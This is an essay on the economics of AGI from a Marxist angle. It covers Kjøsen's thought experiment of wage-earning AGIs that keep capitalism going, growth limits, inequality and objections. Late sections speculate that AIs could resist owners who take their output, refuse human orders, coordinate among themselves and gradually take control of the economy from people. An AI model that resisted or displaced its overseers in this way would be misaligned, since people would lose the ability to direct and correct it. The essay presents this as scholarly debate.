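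How soon scarce resources matter depends on how easily machines can make up for them. Suppose they can do so fairly easily, as when builders put up taller buildings on expensive land. Suppose also that 1% more machines raises output by 0.9% when land and materials are fixed, and that output per unit of capital starts at one, with capital growing by 25% a year. Capital still grows by 10% a year after the number of machines has risen a thousandfold, and it stops growing only when there are 60 million times as many machines as at the start. In this case, scarce resources slow growth so gradually that they hardly weaken the singularity claim.

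If some resource has no substitute, growth stops much sooner. Energy is the most likely candidate. People use about 20 terawatts, while the Earth receives about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight. Energy use would equal all of that sunlight in about 40 years if it grew by 25% a year, or in about 185 years if it grew by 5%. Output could grow faster than energy use for a time, but physical laws limit how much energy can be saved. Aghion and colleagues note that computers have become about 10<sup>11</sup> times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly and have little room left to improve. The best gas-fired plants already turn more than 60% of their fuel's heat into electricity, so even a perfect plant would produce less than twice as much electricity from the same fuel.

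Shortages could also slow growth long before anything ran out, because mines, power lines and chip factories take years to build. Better machines could shorten those delays, but some steps, such as letting concrete harden or testing a new reactor's safety, would still take time.

Scarce resources would affect wages as well as growth. Trammell and Korinek find that wages in a fully automated economy could rise or fall, depending partly on how important natural resources are. If land and energy are plentiful, people can still earn something even when machines do every job better, because their work adds to output. But workers need food, space and fuel. If machines could make more valuable use of the same land and energy, their owners could outbid people for them, and wages might no longer cover the cost of staying alive.

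## The thought experiment of capitalism continuing without human beings

In economists' models, machines can keep multiplying without human workers, but capital in Marx's sense could not grow without them, because it grows out of unpaid human work. Atle Mikkola Kjøsen, who teaches media studies at the University of Western Ontario, argues that capitalism could nevertheless continue without human beings if intelligent machines had to sell their labour-power to survive, as workers do now.

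### A science-fiction premise

Kjøsen developed the idea over several years. In *Human Material in the Communication of Capital* (2013), he asked whether Marx's economics could do without the special place it gives to human beings. He described people as programmable matter that helps value move through capital's circuit, in which money becomes goods and goods become more money. The same year he wrote the paper "Do Androids Dream of Surplus Value?", and in 2018 he published a German article with the same title, "Träumen Androiden vom Mehrwert?". He also takes up the question in a draft, "Perfect Machines", and in the third chapter of *Inhuman Power* (Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff, 2019).

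In the draft, Kjøsen takes the singularity and its date from Kurzweil. He uses AGI as a science-fiction writer would, supposing it exists and working out what would follow. This made sense at the time, since AGI was the goal of only 45 projects worldwide when the book came out, according to Khreiche's *Book Review* (2020).

Kurzweil assumes that business will survive the singularity. In their introduction to a special issue of the Marxist journal New Proposals (2021), Steinhoff and Kjøsen point out that he expects the singularity to transform every part of life, and even death, yet still expects people to need "business models". He doesn't explain where profit would come from then. Kjøsen tries to answer that question using Marx's theory.

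### Labour, machines and profit

Marx distinguished labour, the activity of working, from labour-power, the ability to work. A worker sells labour-power for a day or a week. In his theory, the value of a product is the labour time that society normally needs to make it, including the time that went into its materials and equipment. The value of labour-power is the time needed to produce what the worker lives on. If a worker's food, housing and other needs take four hours a day to produce, and the working day lasts eight hours, the employer pays four hours' worth of value and receives eight. The other four hours are surplus value, the source of profit.

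In Marx's theory, a machine is the product of earlier labour and passes its value on to the goods it helps to make, a little at a time, until it wears out. For example, a machine worth 1,000 that makes 10,000 shirts adds 0.1 to the value of each shirt. It can never pass on more than it is worth. Marx called such long-lasting equipment fixed capital. He called the money spent on wages variable capital, because workers add more value than they receive. Most economists reject this theory, but Wright, in *Why Machines Don’t Create Value*, defends its central claim that human labour alone is the ultimate cause of profit.

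If the theory is right, automation threatens profit. Suppose that firms spend 100 a year on machinery and wages, that the machinery wears out within the year, and that workers add twice as much value as they receive in wages.

| Degree of automation | Machinery | Wages | Surplus value | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial | 80 | 20 | 20 | 20% |
| Nearly complete | 95 | 5 | 5 | 5% |
| Complete | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

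Firms can resist this fall for a while. Better machines make food and clothing cheaper, so employers can pay lower wages and keep more of the value that workers add. Marx called this gain relative surplus value. But the workers in the second row add only 10 in total, so the surplus could not exceed 10 even if they were paid nothing.

Individual firms still have good reason to automate. Suppose the outlay of 100 in the first row produces 100 shirts worth 120, or 1.20 each. One firm buys new machines that let it make 120 shirts for the same outlay. It can still sell them at 1.20, so it takes in 144 and earns a profit of 44. Its competitors have to buy the same machines or lose their customers. Once every firm has the machines, the second row applies, and 120 shirts are worth only 105, or about 0.88 each, which leaves a profit of 5.

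In Marx's theory, however, competition spreads surplus value across the economy, so a factory without workers can profit from surplus value that workers produce elsewhere. A single automated industry would therefore not cause a crisis. The Marxist philosopher George Caffentzis argues that more automation in one sector always leads to more labour-intensive work in another. The problem that interests Kjøsen arises only if machines replace workers everywhere.

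### The Fragment on Machines

Marx considered something close to that case in the *Grundrisse*, notebooks he wrote for his own use in 1857 and 1858. In a passage now known as the "Fragment on Machines", he imagines an industry so advanced that its output depends mainly on science and machinery and hardly at all on hours of human work. Workers supervise the machines instead of making the product themselves.

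Labour time then stops being a sensible measure of wealth. This undoes the law of value, the rule that goods exchange roughly in proportion to the labour needed to make them, and production for exchange breaks down. Firms cause this themselves, because competition forces each to cut the labour they all depend on for profit. Marx saw a hopeful side to this, since people would have far more free time to develop their abilities.

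He used the English phrase "general intellect" for the shared knowledge behind such machinery. According to *On the origins of Marx’s general intellect*, he found the idea in a book by the utopian socialist William Thompson, and the phrase recalls the March of Intellect, a British movement for mass education in the 1820s.

Marxists disagree about where this knowledge resides. Post-operaismo, a school of thought that began in Italy, places it in people, who supposedly become more independent of employers as work depends more on communication and ideas. The first chapter of *Inhuman Power* treats the general intellect as knowledge that capitalists have taken from people and built into machines.

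In *Critiquing the New Autonomy of Immaterial Labour*, Steinhoff (2019) tested the more optimistic view by interviewing workers and managers in the AI industry, where that view is most likely to hold. He found that employers were still in control and that capital was becoming more independent of workers. He concluded that the school "mistakes obsolescence for autonomy". His interviews cover only one industry in the late 2010s, so they can't show what would happen under full automation.

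The prediction that full automation would undo the law of value depends on the assumption that only human beings can create value. In a thought experiment, Kjøsen asks what would happen if that assumption were false.

### Whether a machine could labour

Marx reserved the word "labour" for human beings. In *Capital*, he writes that a bee builds better cells than many architects could, but even the worst architect imagines the structure before building it. People also work for a purpose they have chosen, learn from their mistakes and can turn to almost any task. Marx thought animals could do none of this, and he counted a working animal as equipment, like a machine.

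The third chapter of *Inhuman Power* challenges this boundary. Research on animal minds has found more learning and planning than Marx allowed for. More importantly, imagination, purpose and flexibility are abilities that something other than a human could have. The chapter's main example of AI is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Some of its moves were so unexpected that people would have called them creative if a human had made them.

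AlphaGo still didn't labour in Marx's sense, because it could only play Go. *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, a detailed summary of the book, explains that a system confined to one task does not labour, however creative it is. In that respect AlphaGo is more like the bee than the architect. An AGI, by contrast, could take on work nobody had designed it for. It could picture a result, plan how to reach it and change the plan when something went wrong. The book acknowledges that the AI of its time lacked imagination.

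This test is easier to pass than Kurzweil's test for AGI, which requires a machine to match experts in every field. Even the worst architect labours, so a machine as flexible as an ordinary worker would qualify.

The machine might not have to be conscious either. Marx described human work as conscious activity, but Dyer-Witheford and colleagues think intelligence may turn out to be separable from consciousness. Ramírez Chaves (2026), reviewing the Spanish translation, *Poder inhumano*, identifies labour without consciousness as a central part of their forecast. This idea lets them judge a machine by what it can do, without addressing whether it has experiences.

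### Why labouring is not enough

Dyer-Witheford and colleagues reject the argument that an AGI would create value simply because it can labour. In Marx's theory, labour creates value only under certain social conditions. A father who cooks dinner for his children labours, but he creates no value in Marx's sense because he is not producing anything for sale. Surplus value also requires an employer who buys labour-power and sells what it produces.

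An AGI that a firm owns does not meet the second condition. The firm buys it once, runs it as long as it likes and switches it off when something better appears. However intelligent the AGI is, it is still a machine and passes on only its own value. Marx reasoned similarly about slavery, comparing the money an owner spends on buying a slave to money spent on fixed capital.

A better machine doesn't change this. In the *Grundrisse*, Marx wrote that a machine would match its concept most fully if it lasted forever, like a perpetual motion machine. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues update this idea with an automaton of the kind von Neumann described, which gathers raw materials and makes copies of itself. Such a machine would cost almost nothing to replace, so it would add almost nothing to the price of its products. As long as people still worked for wages, this would increase relative surplus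 value by lowering the cost of their food and housing, but once nobody did, there would be no wages to reduce.

Kjøsen's "perfect machine" is therefore one that has stopped being a machine in the economic sense. It has become a worker, and the money spent on it has changed from fixed capital to variable capital. For this to happen, the AGI would have to be free in the two senses that Marx applied to wage workers:

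- *It owns its labour-power.* The AGI is a legal person that can sign a contract and sell its labour-power for a limited time. Nobody can buy the AGI itself.
- *It owns nothing else it could live on.* Other parties own the power stations and data centres, so the AGI has to buy electricity and computing power, and it can pay for them only by working.

Competition would keep an AGI working. It would have to update its own software to keep up with other AGIs, much as people retrain to stay employable. In a review of the book, Bozkurt (2023) describes this as the AGI's move from fixed capital to proletarianization, the process by which people lose other ways of making a living and come to depend on wages.

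Continuing the earlier example, suppose firms spend 95 on ordinary machinery and pay AGI workers 5, which covers their electricity and computing power. The AGIs add 25 of new value. Subtracting their pay leaves a surplus of 20 on the 100 spent, so the rate of profit returns to 20%.

| Who does the work | Machinery | Pay | New value | Surplus value | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5% |
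| AGIs that firms own | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AGIs that work for wages | 95 | 5 | 25 | 20 | 20% |

In the second row, the firms still spend 5 on electricity and computing power, but this counts as a running cost of their machines. The AGIs in the last two rows could be physically identical and make the same goods. The only difference is their legal and economic position, which determines whether there is any profit.

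The size of the profit depends on how much value the AGIs add relative to their pay. They add five times their pay, while the people in the first row add only twice theirs. If AGIs also added only twice their pay, the rate of profit would be 5%. Kjøsen's mechanism can therefore keep profit above zero, but restoring it to its old level requires cheap AGI workers.

Capitalism also needs employers and customers. Marx regarded the individual capitalist as a personification of capital, someone who seeks to turn money into more money. *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence* suggests that software could also fill this role, and points to stock trading, where algorithms made half of all equity trades in 2018 and human traders a tenth. AGI workers would buy electricity and computing power, and firms would buy machinery from one another. Machines could in principle take over every role in the economy,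 though Ramírez Chaves doubts that one AI could exploit another.

### Debts to Deleuze, Guattari and Land

The French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari had already described an economy in which human beings have no special place. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), they treat bodies, tools and institutions as parts of larger machines, and capitalism as a process that keeps breaking up the customs and social ties that hold those parts in place. If a worker is one part among others, another kind of part could do the same job. Kjøsen's 2013 description of people as programmable matter follows similar reasoning.

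Kjøsen keeps Marx's rule that machines add no new value and asks how a machine could become a worker. He does not rely on Deleuze and Guattari's idea of a "machinic" surplus value that comes from automated equipment itself. If he did, an ordinary machine could produce surplus value, and he would hardly need the rest of his argument.

The British philosopher Nick Land drew a more extreme conclusion from Deleuze and Guattari in the 1990s. He describes capitalism as a feedback loop in which profit pays for technology and technology brings in more profit, with AI as the outcome. The title of his 2014 essay, "The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence", sums up his claim that capitalism and AI are a single process with a single end. In his view, human beings helped to start this process but can't stop it, and it will eventually continue without them.

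Land welcomes this outcome. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues, whom Sam Popowich quotes in New Proposals, sum up his position as "capital's emancipation from the human". They take it seriously as a description of where capitalism could lead, but regard it as a disaster. Land's loop requires profit to continue after people have gone, which Marx's theory rules out unless something else can create surplus value. In their account, Kjøsen's wage-earning AGI is meant to do this, so a Marxist cannot dismiss Land's future simply by pointing out that machines create no value.

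### Why Kjøsen rejects left accelerationism

Left accelerationists draw the opposite political conclusion from automation and think socialists should want it to go faster. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams in *Inventing the Future*, Paul Mason in *Postcapitalism* and Aaron Bastani in *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* hope that technology developed under capitalism can take society beyond it. Machines would do most of the work, people would no longer depend on wages, and computers would help plan the economy.

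Kjøsen's thought experiment removes one reason to hope that automation will end capitalism. If full automation destroyed profit, as the Fragment on Machines suggests, capitalism would undermine itself by automating. But if AGIs can produce surplus value, capitalism could automate every human job and continue. Steinhoff and Kjøsen warn that "accelerating the process", a phrase from *Anti-Oedipus*, might lead only to Kurzweil's superintelligent business models.

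Kjøsen and his co-authors also raise an objection that doesn't depend on AGI. Workers can win concessions because production stops when they strike, and automation weakens this threat long before all work is automated. Dyer-Witheford told Justie, in *The Rise of AI-Capitalism*, that the danger is less joblessness than powerlessness, "a labor force without force". Faster automation would then leave workers with less power to bring about the change of ownership that left accelerationists want. Steinhoff and Kjøsen complain that left accelerationists have dropped the conflict between capital and labour from their account and say little about how capitalism would end.

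This second objection is stronger because it requires only machines that can replace many workers, and it would still hold if Marx's theory of value were wrong. But it is not decisive, because people who lose power as workers still have power as voters, and governments could tax the owners of machines or take over the machines.

Dyer-Witheford does not rule out good uses of AI. He favours starting with refusal, through strikes, protests by technology workers and campaigns against surveillance, to give the public time to decide how AI should develop. *Inhuman Power* then calls for collective ownership of AI and much shorter working hours.

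### An obsolete humanity

Marx expected mechanization to produce a surplus population, people whom employers do not currently need but can hire when business improves. With AGI workers, employers might never need to hire them again. In a passage that Khreiche quotes, *Inhuman Power* describes humanity in that case as "outdated hardware unsuitable for running the inverted world of capital". Firms would still buy labour-power, make goods and earn profits, but human needs would no longer affect what they produced.

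The book also considers a future in which people keep up by becoming transhumans, enhanced by technology far beyond ordinary human abilities, and work for wages until the heat death of the universe. This is close to Kurzweil's merger of people and machines, except that the enhanced people still need jobs. Anyone who refused the enhancements would lose out to those who accepted them, so the merger would be voluntary only in a formal sense. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues think only a communist revolution can prevent both outcomes.

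They don't claim that capitalism without human beings is certain, and they don't expect a sudden change. Dyer-Witheford describes a "slow tsunami" in which capital marginalizes its workforce over centuries and then discards it. He compares this to the early history of capitalism in reverse. Landowners once drove people off the land and into factories, and now firms would gradually push them out of work. This timetable is very different from the one Kjøsen's draft borrows from Kurzweil.

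### Which steps need a singularity

Kjøsen starts from the singularity, but most of the steps in his argument don't require it.

| Step | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Profit falls as machines replace workers | Ordinary automation, if Marx's theory is right |
| A machine labours | AGI with imagination, purpose and flexibility |
| A machine produces surplus value | AGI that has to sell its labour-power, and laws that let it |
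| Employers no longer need people | AGI and robots that cost less than human workers |
| Machines replace human owners and customers | AGI that can own property and make contracts |
| AGI workers redesign themselves without limit | Recursive self-improvement |
| Enhanced people compete for wages | Kurzweil's merger of people and machines |
| It happens by 2045 | Kurzweil's forecast |

The singularity matters mainly to the last three rows. *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence* describes an AGI that can access its own design and improve itself without end, and associates it with a "fully developed" AI capitalism. Such an AGI could make human workers uncompetitive very quickly. It might also reduce its upkeep each year, which would raise surplus value as long as the value it added did not fall as fast.

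The central claim does not depend on AGI improving itself far beyond the human level. If self-improvement stopped near that level, firms could still hire AGIs that had to earn money for electricity, and with the same pay and output, the rate of profit in the example would still be 20%.

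## Objections to carrying capital past the singularity

Kjøsen's scenario requires AGIs that work for wages, buyers for what they make, and property rights that survive the arrival of superintelligence. Some Marxists deny that a machine could create value. Other objections, about customers, ownership and the limits of prediction, don't depend on Marx and would apply to any economy that machines run.

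### Whether only human labour creates value

Marxists often defend Marx's position by saying that value is a relation between people, so a machine cannot create it. Wright agrees with Marx's conclusion but calls this defence dogmatic, because it repeats the theory without giving a reason to believe it. An economist could just as well measure every cost in oil or corn and speak of "surplus oil value".

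Wright tests Marx's theory by imagining a taxi driver hidden in a box. The company replaces the driver with a robot that costs as much as the driver's wage and does the same work. Customers notice no difference and profit stays the same, so the robot seems to produce surplus value. Wright replies that Marx's theory explains changes in profit, which this test leaves out. If people start to want restaurant meals delivered, human drivers will notice and earn extra money by delivering them, while the robots will go on carrying passengers. People can find ways to work harder or better in any job, and Wright argues that value comes from this general ability.

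He accepts that machines would also create value if they gained the same general ability, though at first only until they became obsolete. His defence of Marx therefore comes to support Kjøsen's conclusion as machines become more flexible. It even makes that conclusion easier to reach, because such a machine would create value whether or not a firm owned it. Cockshott and Renaud (2016) also question the line between human and non-human work, drawing on modern biology and on a theory of information and energy that covers both kinds.

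In *En letras de sangre y fuego*, a Spanish edition of his essays, Caffentzis defends Marx by arguing that labour creates value because workers can refuse to work. Even someone who has sold a day's labour-power can refuse, like the clerk in Herman Melville's story "Bartleby", who tells his employer that he would prefer not to. Caffentzis starts from a 1930s thesis by the logician Alonzo Church, which implies that a computer can carry out any step-by-step procedure that a person can. Machines could then, in principle, do any work that follows rules, so if value came from something workers do, machines could create it too.

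In the blog post *Post Post Work Post*, which draws on the same essay, Sandwichman (2016) makes the point in terms of time. Employers gain command over time that workers would like to keep for themselves, but a robot wants no time off, so employers have none to take from it.

The argument from refusal is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts Marx, because Caffentzis reaches it by elimination after assuming that machines do not create value. Wright also rejects it, because refusal explains why profit stops during a strike but not why profit appears when people work. Profit also stops when a machine breaks down.

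Kjøsen's best reply is that a worker's social position matters, not what the worker is made of. An AGI that owned its labour-power could turn down a job, so it could pass the test of refusal. Sandwichman's condition is harder to meet, because the AGI would also need to want the time for purposes of its own. Designers might build AGIs with or without such purposes, so the objection depends on how AGIs are designed and does not rule out machine workers in principle.

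### Why anyone would free an AGI

Kjøsen's reply works only for AGIs that nobody owns, and an owner has little reason to free one. Suppose an AGI brings in 30 a year and costs 5 in electricity and computing power, so its owner keeps 25. An owner who freed the AGI and hired it back at a wage of 5 would keep 25 at best, and the AGI could ask for higher pay or leave for a competitor.

In Marx's theory, though, a choice that benefits each firm can eliminate profits for all of them. In the example used to explain Kjøsen's mechanism, firms made no profit when they all owned their AGIs and 20% when they all paid wages. They would do better as a group if the law forbade owning AGIs, even though each firm would prefer to own one. Marx described a similar conflict in nineteenth-century Britain, where long hours were wearing out the workforce but competition kept individual factory owners from shortening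 them, so Parliament had to set limits. If profits collapsed, a government might free AGIs for a similar reason. If Marx's theory is wrong, profits would not collapse in this way, and governments would not have this reason to free AGIs.

Owners might also want to avoid losing money when a better model makes their AGI obsolete. They can do that by renting an AGI from another company, much as firms now pay for AI by use, but the AGI would still be somebody's property.

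The AI researcher Beren Millidge likewise sees little direct economic incentive to build independent AIs when firms could have AIs that follow human wishes. He thinks independent AIs are more likely to appear by mistake, through hostile people's actions, or because firms gradually give AI more autonomy. Any of these could produce AGIs that control their own labour-power without any owner choosing to free them.

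AGI workers would also have to stay poor. An AGI that earned more than its upkeep could save, buy a data centre and stop working for others. Cheap copying might prevent this, since new copies could compete for jobs until pay barely covered electricity and computing power. Such low pay would keep AGI workers in the position Kjøsen describes more reliably than laws would.

### Full automation and the end of exchange value

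Among the left accelerationists, the journalist Paul Mason gives the most specific account of how automation would end capitalism. In *Postcapitalism* (2015), he argues that digital goods cost almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes their prices towards zero and firms can charge for them only by building monopolies. As machines also reduce the labour needed to make physical goods, he expects free goods and shared production to replace markets. Sandwichman quotes his proposal to speed up automation with a tax-funded basic income and a much shorter working day.

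Caffentzis uses alchemy to illustrate a contradiction in what firms are trying to do. Alchemists who learned to turn steel into gold would have made gold cheap and defeated their own purpose. The everlasting machine that Marx imagined would also make its products cheap.

Caffentzis doesn't expect firms to reach that point, because economists in the 1960s promised his generation a life of leisure that never came. Between 1970 and 1993, the number of Americans in paid work outside farming rose from 69 million to 107 million and their average working week grew by an hour, so the total amount of paid work increased by 57%. These figures are strong evidence against the 1960s forecasts but weaker evidence against Mason, because people moved into jobs that the machines of the time could not do, and an AGI with a capable body could do those jobs too.

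Other Marxists dispute the prediction's basis in Marx's Fragment on Machines. *Beyond the Fragment* argues that Mason adopted a misreading of it from post-operaismo. It holds that value rests on class conflict, so new kinds of work do not abolish value just because their hours are hard to measure. Spence argues in *Marx against Marx* that the Fragment is mainly about fixed capital and takes too narrow a view of labour and value. These readings make the Fragment poor support for Mason's forecast, but they do not settle what would happen if nobody worked.

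Scarcity is a more serious difficulty for Mason. Suppose a shirt costs 5, of which 3 pays for labour, including the labour in the machines, and 2 for land and natural resources. Automating everything could remove the 3, but people would still compete for the land and resources, and their owners could charge for their use. Marx accepted that uncultivated land has a price although no labour went into it. But he held that landowners' rent comes out of surplus value that workers produce elsewhere, so in his theory an economy without workers would have nothing to pay rent from. In standard economics, rent does not depend on workers' surplus value, so full automation would make many goods very cheap but leave private property and exchange in place, unless people chose to abolish them.

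### Customers and the reason to invest

The software entrepreneur Martin Ford argued in *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009), without relying on Marx, that automating most ordinary jobs takes less advanced technology than the singularity does, so it will happen first. He reasoned that people who have lost their jobs will buy less, and that firms that cannot sell their products will have no reason to invest in the research that would lead to the singularity.

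Suppose an economy produces 100 a year. Workers earn 60 and spend it, and owners receive 40, which they spend or invest. If machines take over half the work at little cost, workers earn 30 and owners could receive 70. Firms can then sell everything only if somebody else spends the 30 that workers no longer spend. Owners have enough income to do so, but one rich person will not buy the thousands of cars that workers would have bought.

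AGI workers could not fill the gap by themselves. In the example where AGIs earn wages, firms make goods worth 120. They buy 95 of machinery from one another to replace what has worn out, and the AGIs spend their pay of 5. This leaves 20, equal to the surplus value, unsold unless someone else buys it. Higher pay would let the AGIs buy more, but it would reduce profit by the same amount.

Firms could buy the surplus output as new machinery. In 1905, the Russian economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky claimed that capital could keep growing this way even if machines replaced every worker except one. Factories would make machines for other factories, and each year's surplus would go into expanding production. The arithmetic is consistent, but *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht 2026) gives a reason to doubt that firms would keep investing. They pay for machines because consumers value what the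 machines make. A factory may produce its trillionth chip as easily as its first, but if people will pay less for that chip, the return on the factory falls.

Expansion would therefore need someone who wanted its results. This might be a few owners with expensive aims such as settling other planets, governments that wanted larger armies, or AIs with projects of their own. Factories would make fewer cheap clothes and more of whatever these buyers wanted. Ford's argument does not rule out such an economy, though it would be unattractive to everyone else.

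Ford's argument about the transition is stronger. Workers' spending could fall within months, while owners might take years to find new uses for their money, and a long slump would delay investment in AI. Governments could limit the slump by taxing owners and paying everyone an income, a remedy Ford supports. Even without these policies, some investment would continue, because a firm with falling sales still gains by cutting costs, and a government that fears a rival's AI will pay for its own. Weak demand could thus postpone the singularity, but would have to be severe and worldwide to prevent it.

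### Who would own the economy

If a few owners can keep the economy going, it matters who they are and how long they stay in charge. Capital could become more powerful after AGI, because money would buy results more easily. An investor who wants an outstanding researcher today has to recognise one and persuade them to take the job. After AGI, anyone who could pay for the chips could run as many copies of an outstanding AI researcher as they liked. People without capital would lose their bargaining power as workers, and governments would have less to gain from a healthy and well-educated workforce.

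Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explain why inequality could then grow without limit. In the past, diminishing returns to capital limited inequality, because building up capital also raised wages. Machines that need no workers would remove this limit. Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything.

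| What the coefficient describes | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| US income before taxes and benefits | 0.42 |
| Highest national income figure on record (South Africa, 2014) | 0.63 |
| US wealth | 0.75 |
| US ownership of publicly traded shares | Above 0.9 |
| Income after full automation, with equal saving, returns and tax rates | Perhaps 0.95 |

The last figure is an illustration, and Trammell and Patel expect the gap to widen further because the rich tend to save more and earn higher returns. If one fortune grows by 30% a year and another by 25%, for example, the ratio between them doubles about every 18 years. They conclude that nearly everything would eventually belong to those who start out richest and save most. To prevent this, they propose a steeply progressive tax on capital, which governments would have to coordinate because owners could build their robot factories in whichever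 country taxed them least.

Albrecht objects that the prediction that labour's share of income will fall to zero relies on an extreme case. The share reaches zero only if machines can replace people perfectly in every task, or if capital keeps growing faster than labour for ever. If machines replace people easily but not perfectly, capital's share might rise to 60% or 70% and then stop rising. Fast progress also makes machines obsolete sooner. If a machine costs 100, earns 40 a year and loses 30 of its value, the investor makes 10%. If better models make it lose 38, the investor makes 2%, which is less than the 3% to 5% that Albrecht assumes savers want, and investment stops. While people still have jobs, a tax on capital would reduce investment and so lower their wages.

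This is a good objection to treating the end point as a guide to policy now. It is weaker against Kjøsen's scenario, in which machines have already replaced people in every task.

Millidge doubts that owning capital would keep humans in charge. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, landowning aristocrats held most of the capital and controlled politics, but within one or two centuries they had only a minor role. The highest returns came from factories and railways, which were new kinds of capital, and much of the gain went to founders whom the landowners did not control. AIs running new companies could have a similar advantage over human investors, who would understand the businesses less well than the AIs did.

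Even small losses would add up. If people started with the whole economy and lost 1% of their share to AIs in each round of growth, they would have half of it after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks that established owners today probably capture less than half of new value. If people's share halved in every round, it would drop below 1% after seven. But if people lost 1% of their share in each round and regained 1% of the AIs' share, through taxes or trade, the split would settle at half each. People could also grow richer as their share shrank. If it fell to 1% while the economy grew a thousandfold, they would have ten times as much as before, though far less control.

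The two forecasts could both be right, because Trammell and Patel compare rich people with poor people, while Millidge compares people with AIs. Capital could give its owners enormous power over other people for a few decades while both groups lost control to AIs.

Both forecasts also assume that courts keep enforcing property rights. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson finds it contradictory to imagine that property law would stay stable with AI that dominant. His objection is reasonable if the AIs pursue their own aims, since a title deed protects its owner only if someone stronger will enforce it. There is no contradiction if the AIs reliably obey the law or their owners.

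### Prediction past the singularity

If Vinge is right that nobody can foresee a world shaped by superhuman minds, then nobody can say that Marx's laws, or any other economic laws, will hold there. Marx would have had reason to agree, because he thought the laws of capitalism belonged to one period of history. Kjøsen imagines capitalism outlasting human nature, whereas Caffentzis criticises writers who describe capitalism as if it had no beginning and would have no end, such as Adam Smith, who traced it to a natural human tendency to trade.

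The objection weakens Kurzweil's forecast more than Kjøsen's thought experiment. Kurzweil predicts that people will still need business models after the singularity, which requires knowing what superhuman minds will do. Kjøsen describes what would follow if AGIs had to sell their labour-power, and that conditional claim can be true even if nobody can estimate how likely the condition is.

Some constraints also apply to minds of any kind. A computer stops without electricity, and if many AIs compete for a limited supply, those that are good at acquiring it will tend to last longer. But competition might end if a single superintelligence controlled every machine. It could assign work and electricity directly, as a manager does within a firm, without wages, prices or profits. Capitalism can outlast the singularity only if there are several independent owners and some way to enforce contracts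 between them.

It is also doubtful whether a superintelligence would remain a worker without property. Kjøsen's argument requires an AGI that can do any job but cannot secure its own power supply. Wright expects that machines equal to people would probably not take orders from them. Millidge adds that AIs might coordinate more easily than people do, and would have a clear motive to resist if owners took everything they produced. An AGI of roughly human ability might be unable to escape this position, as generations of poor workers were, but this is much harder to believe of a mind far beyond the human level.

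Designers could try to build AGIs that never want to refuse work. Under Caffentzis's version of Marx, however, an AGI that cannot refuse creates no value. Someone who accepts his version would therefore have to choose between obedient machines that yield no surplus value and independent ones that might refuse to work.

### Which objections remain without Marx's theory of value

For anyone who rejects the labour theory of value, several of these objections lose their force.

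| Objection | If Marx's theory is right | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only people create value | Profit ends with human labour, unless Kjøsen's reply succeeds | Falls away |
| Nobody would free an AGI | Owned AGIs add no surplus value, so profit ends | Falls away, because owned AGIs can earn a profit |
| Full automation ends exchange value | Prices lose their basis in labour time | Falls away for anything that stays scarce |
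| Customers disappear | Remains | Remains |
| Owners lose control to AIs | Remains | Remains |
| Nobody can predict past the singularity | Remains | Remains |
| A superintelligence would refuse to work | Remains, and would also cut off surplus value | Remains as a problem of control |

Someone who rejects Marx's theory does not need Kjøsen's wage-earning AGI to explain how capital could continue without humans, because a firm could profit from machines it owned. More simply, AIs could run the firms and reinvest the profits while human owners gradually lost their shares or died out. On this view, Millidge's argument describes how people could drop out of an economy they once owned, and is not an objection to capital continuing past the singularity.
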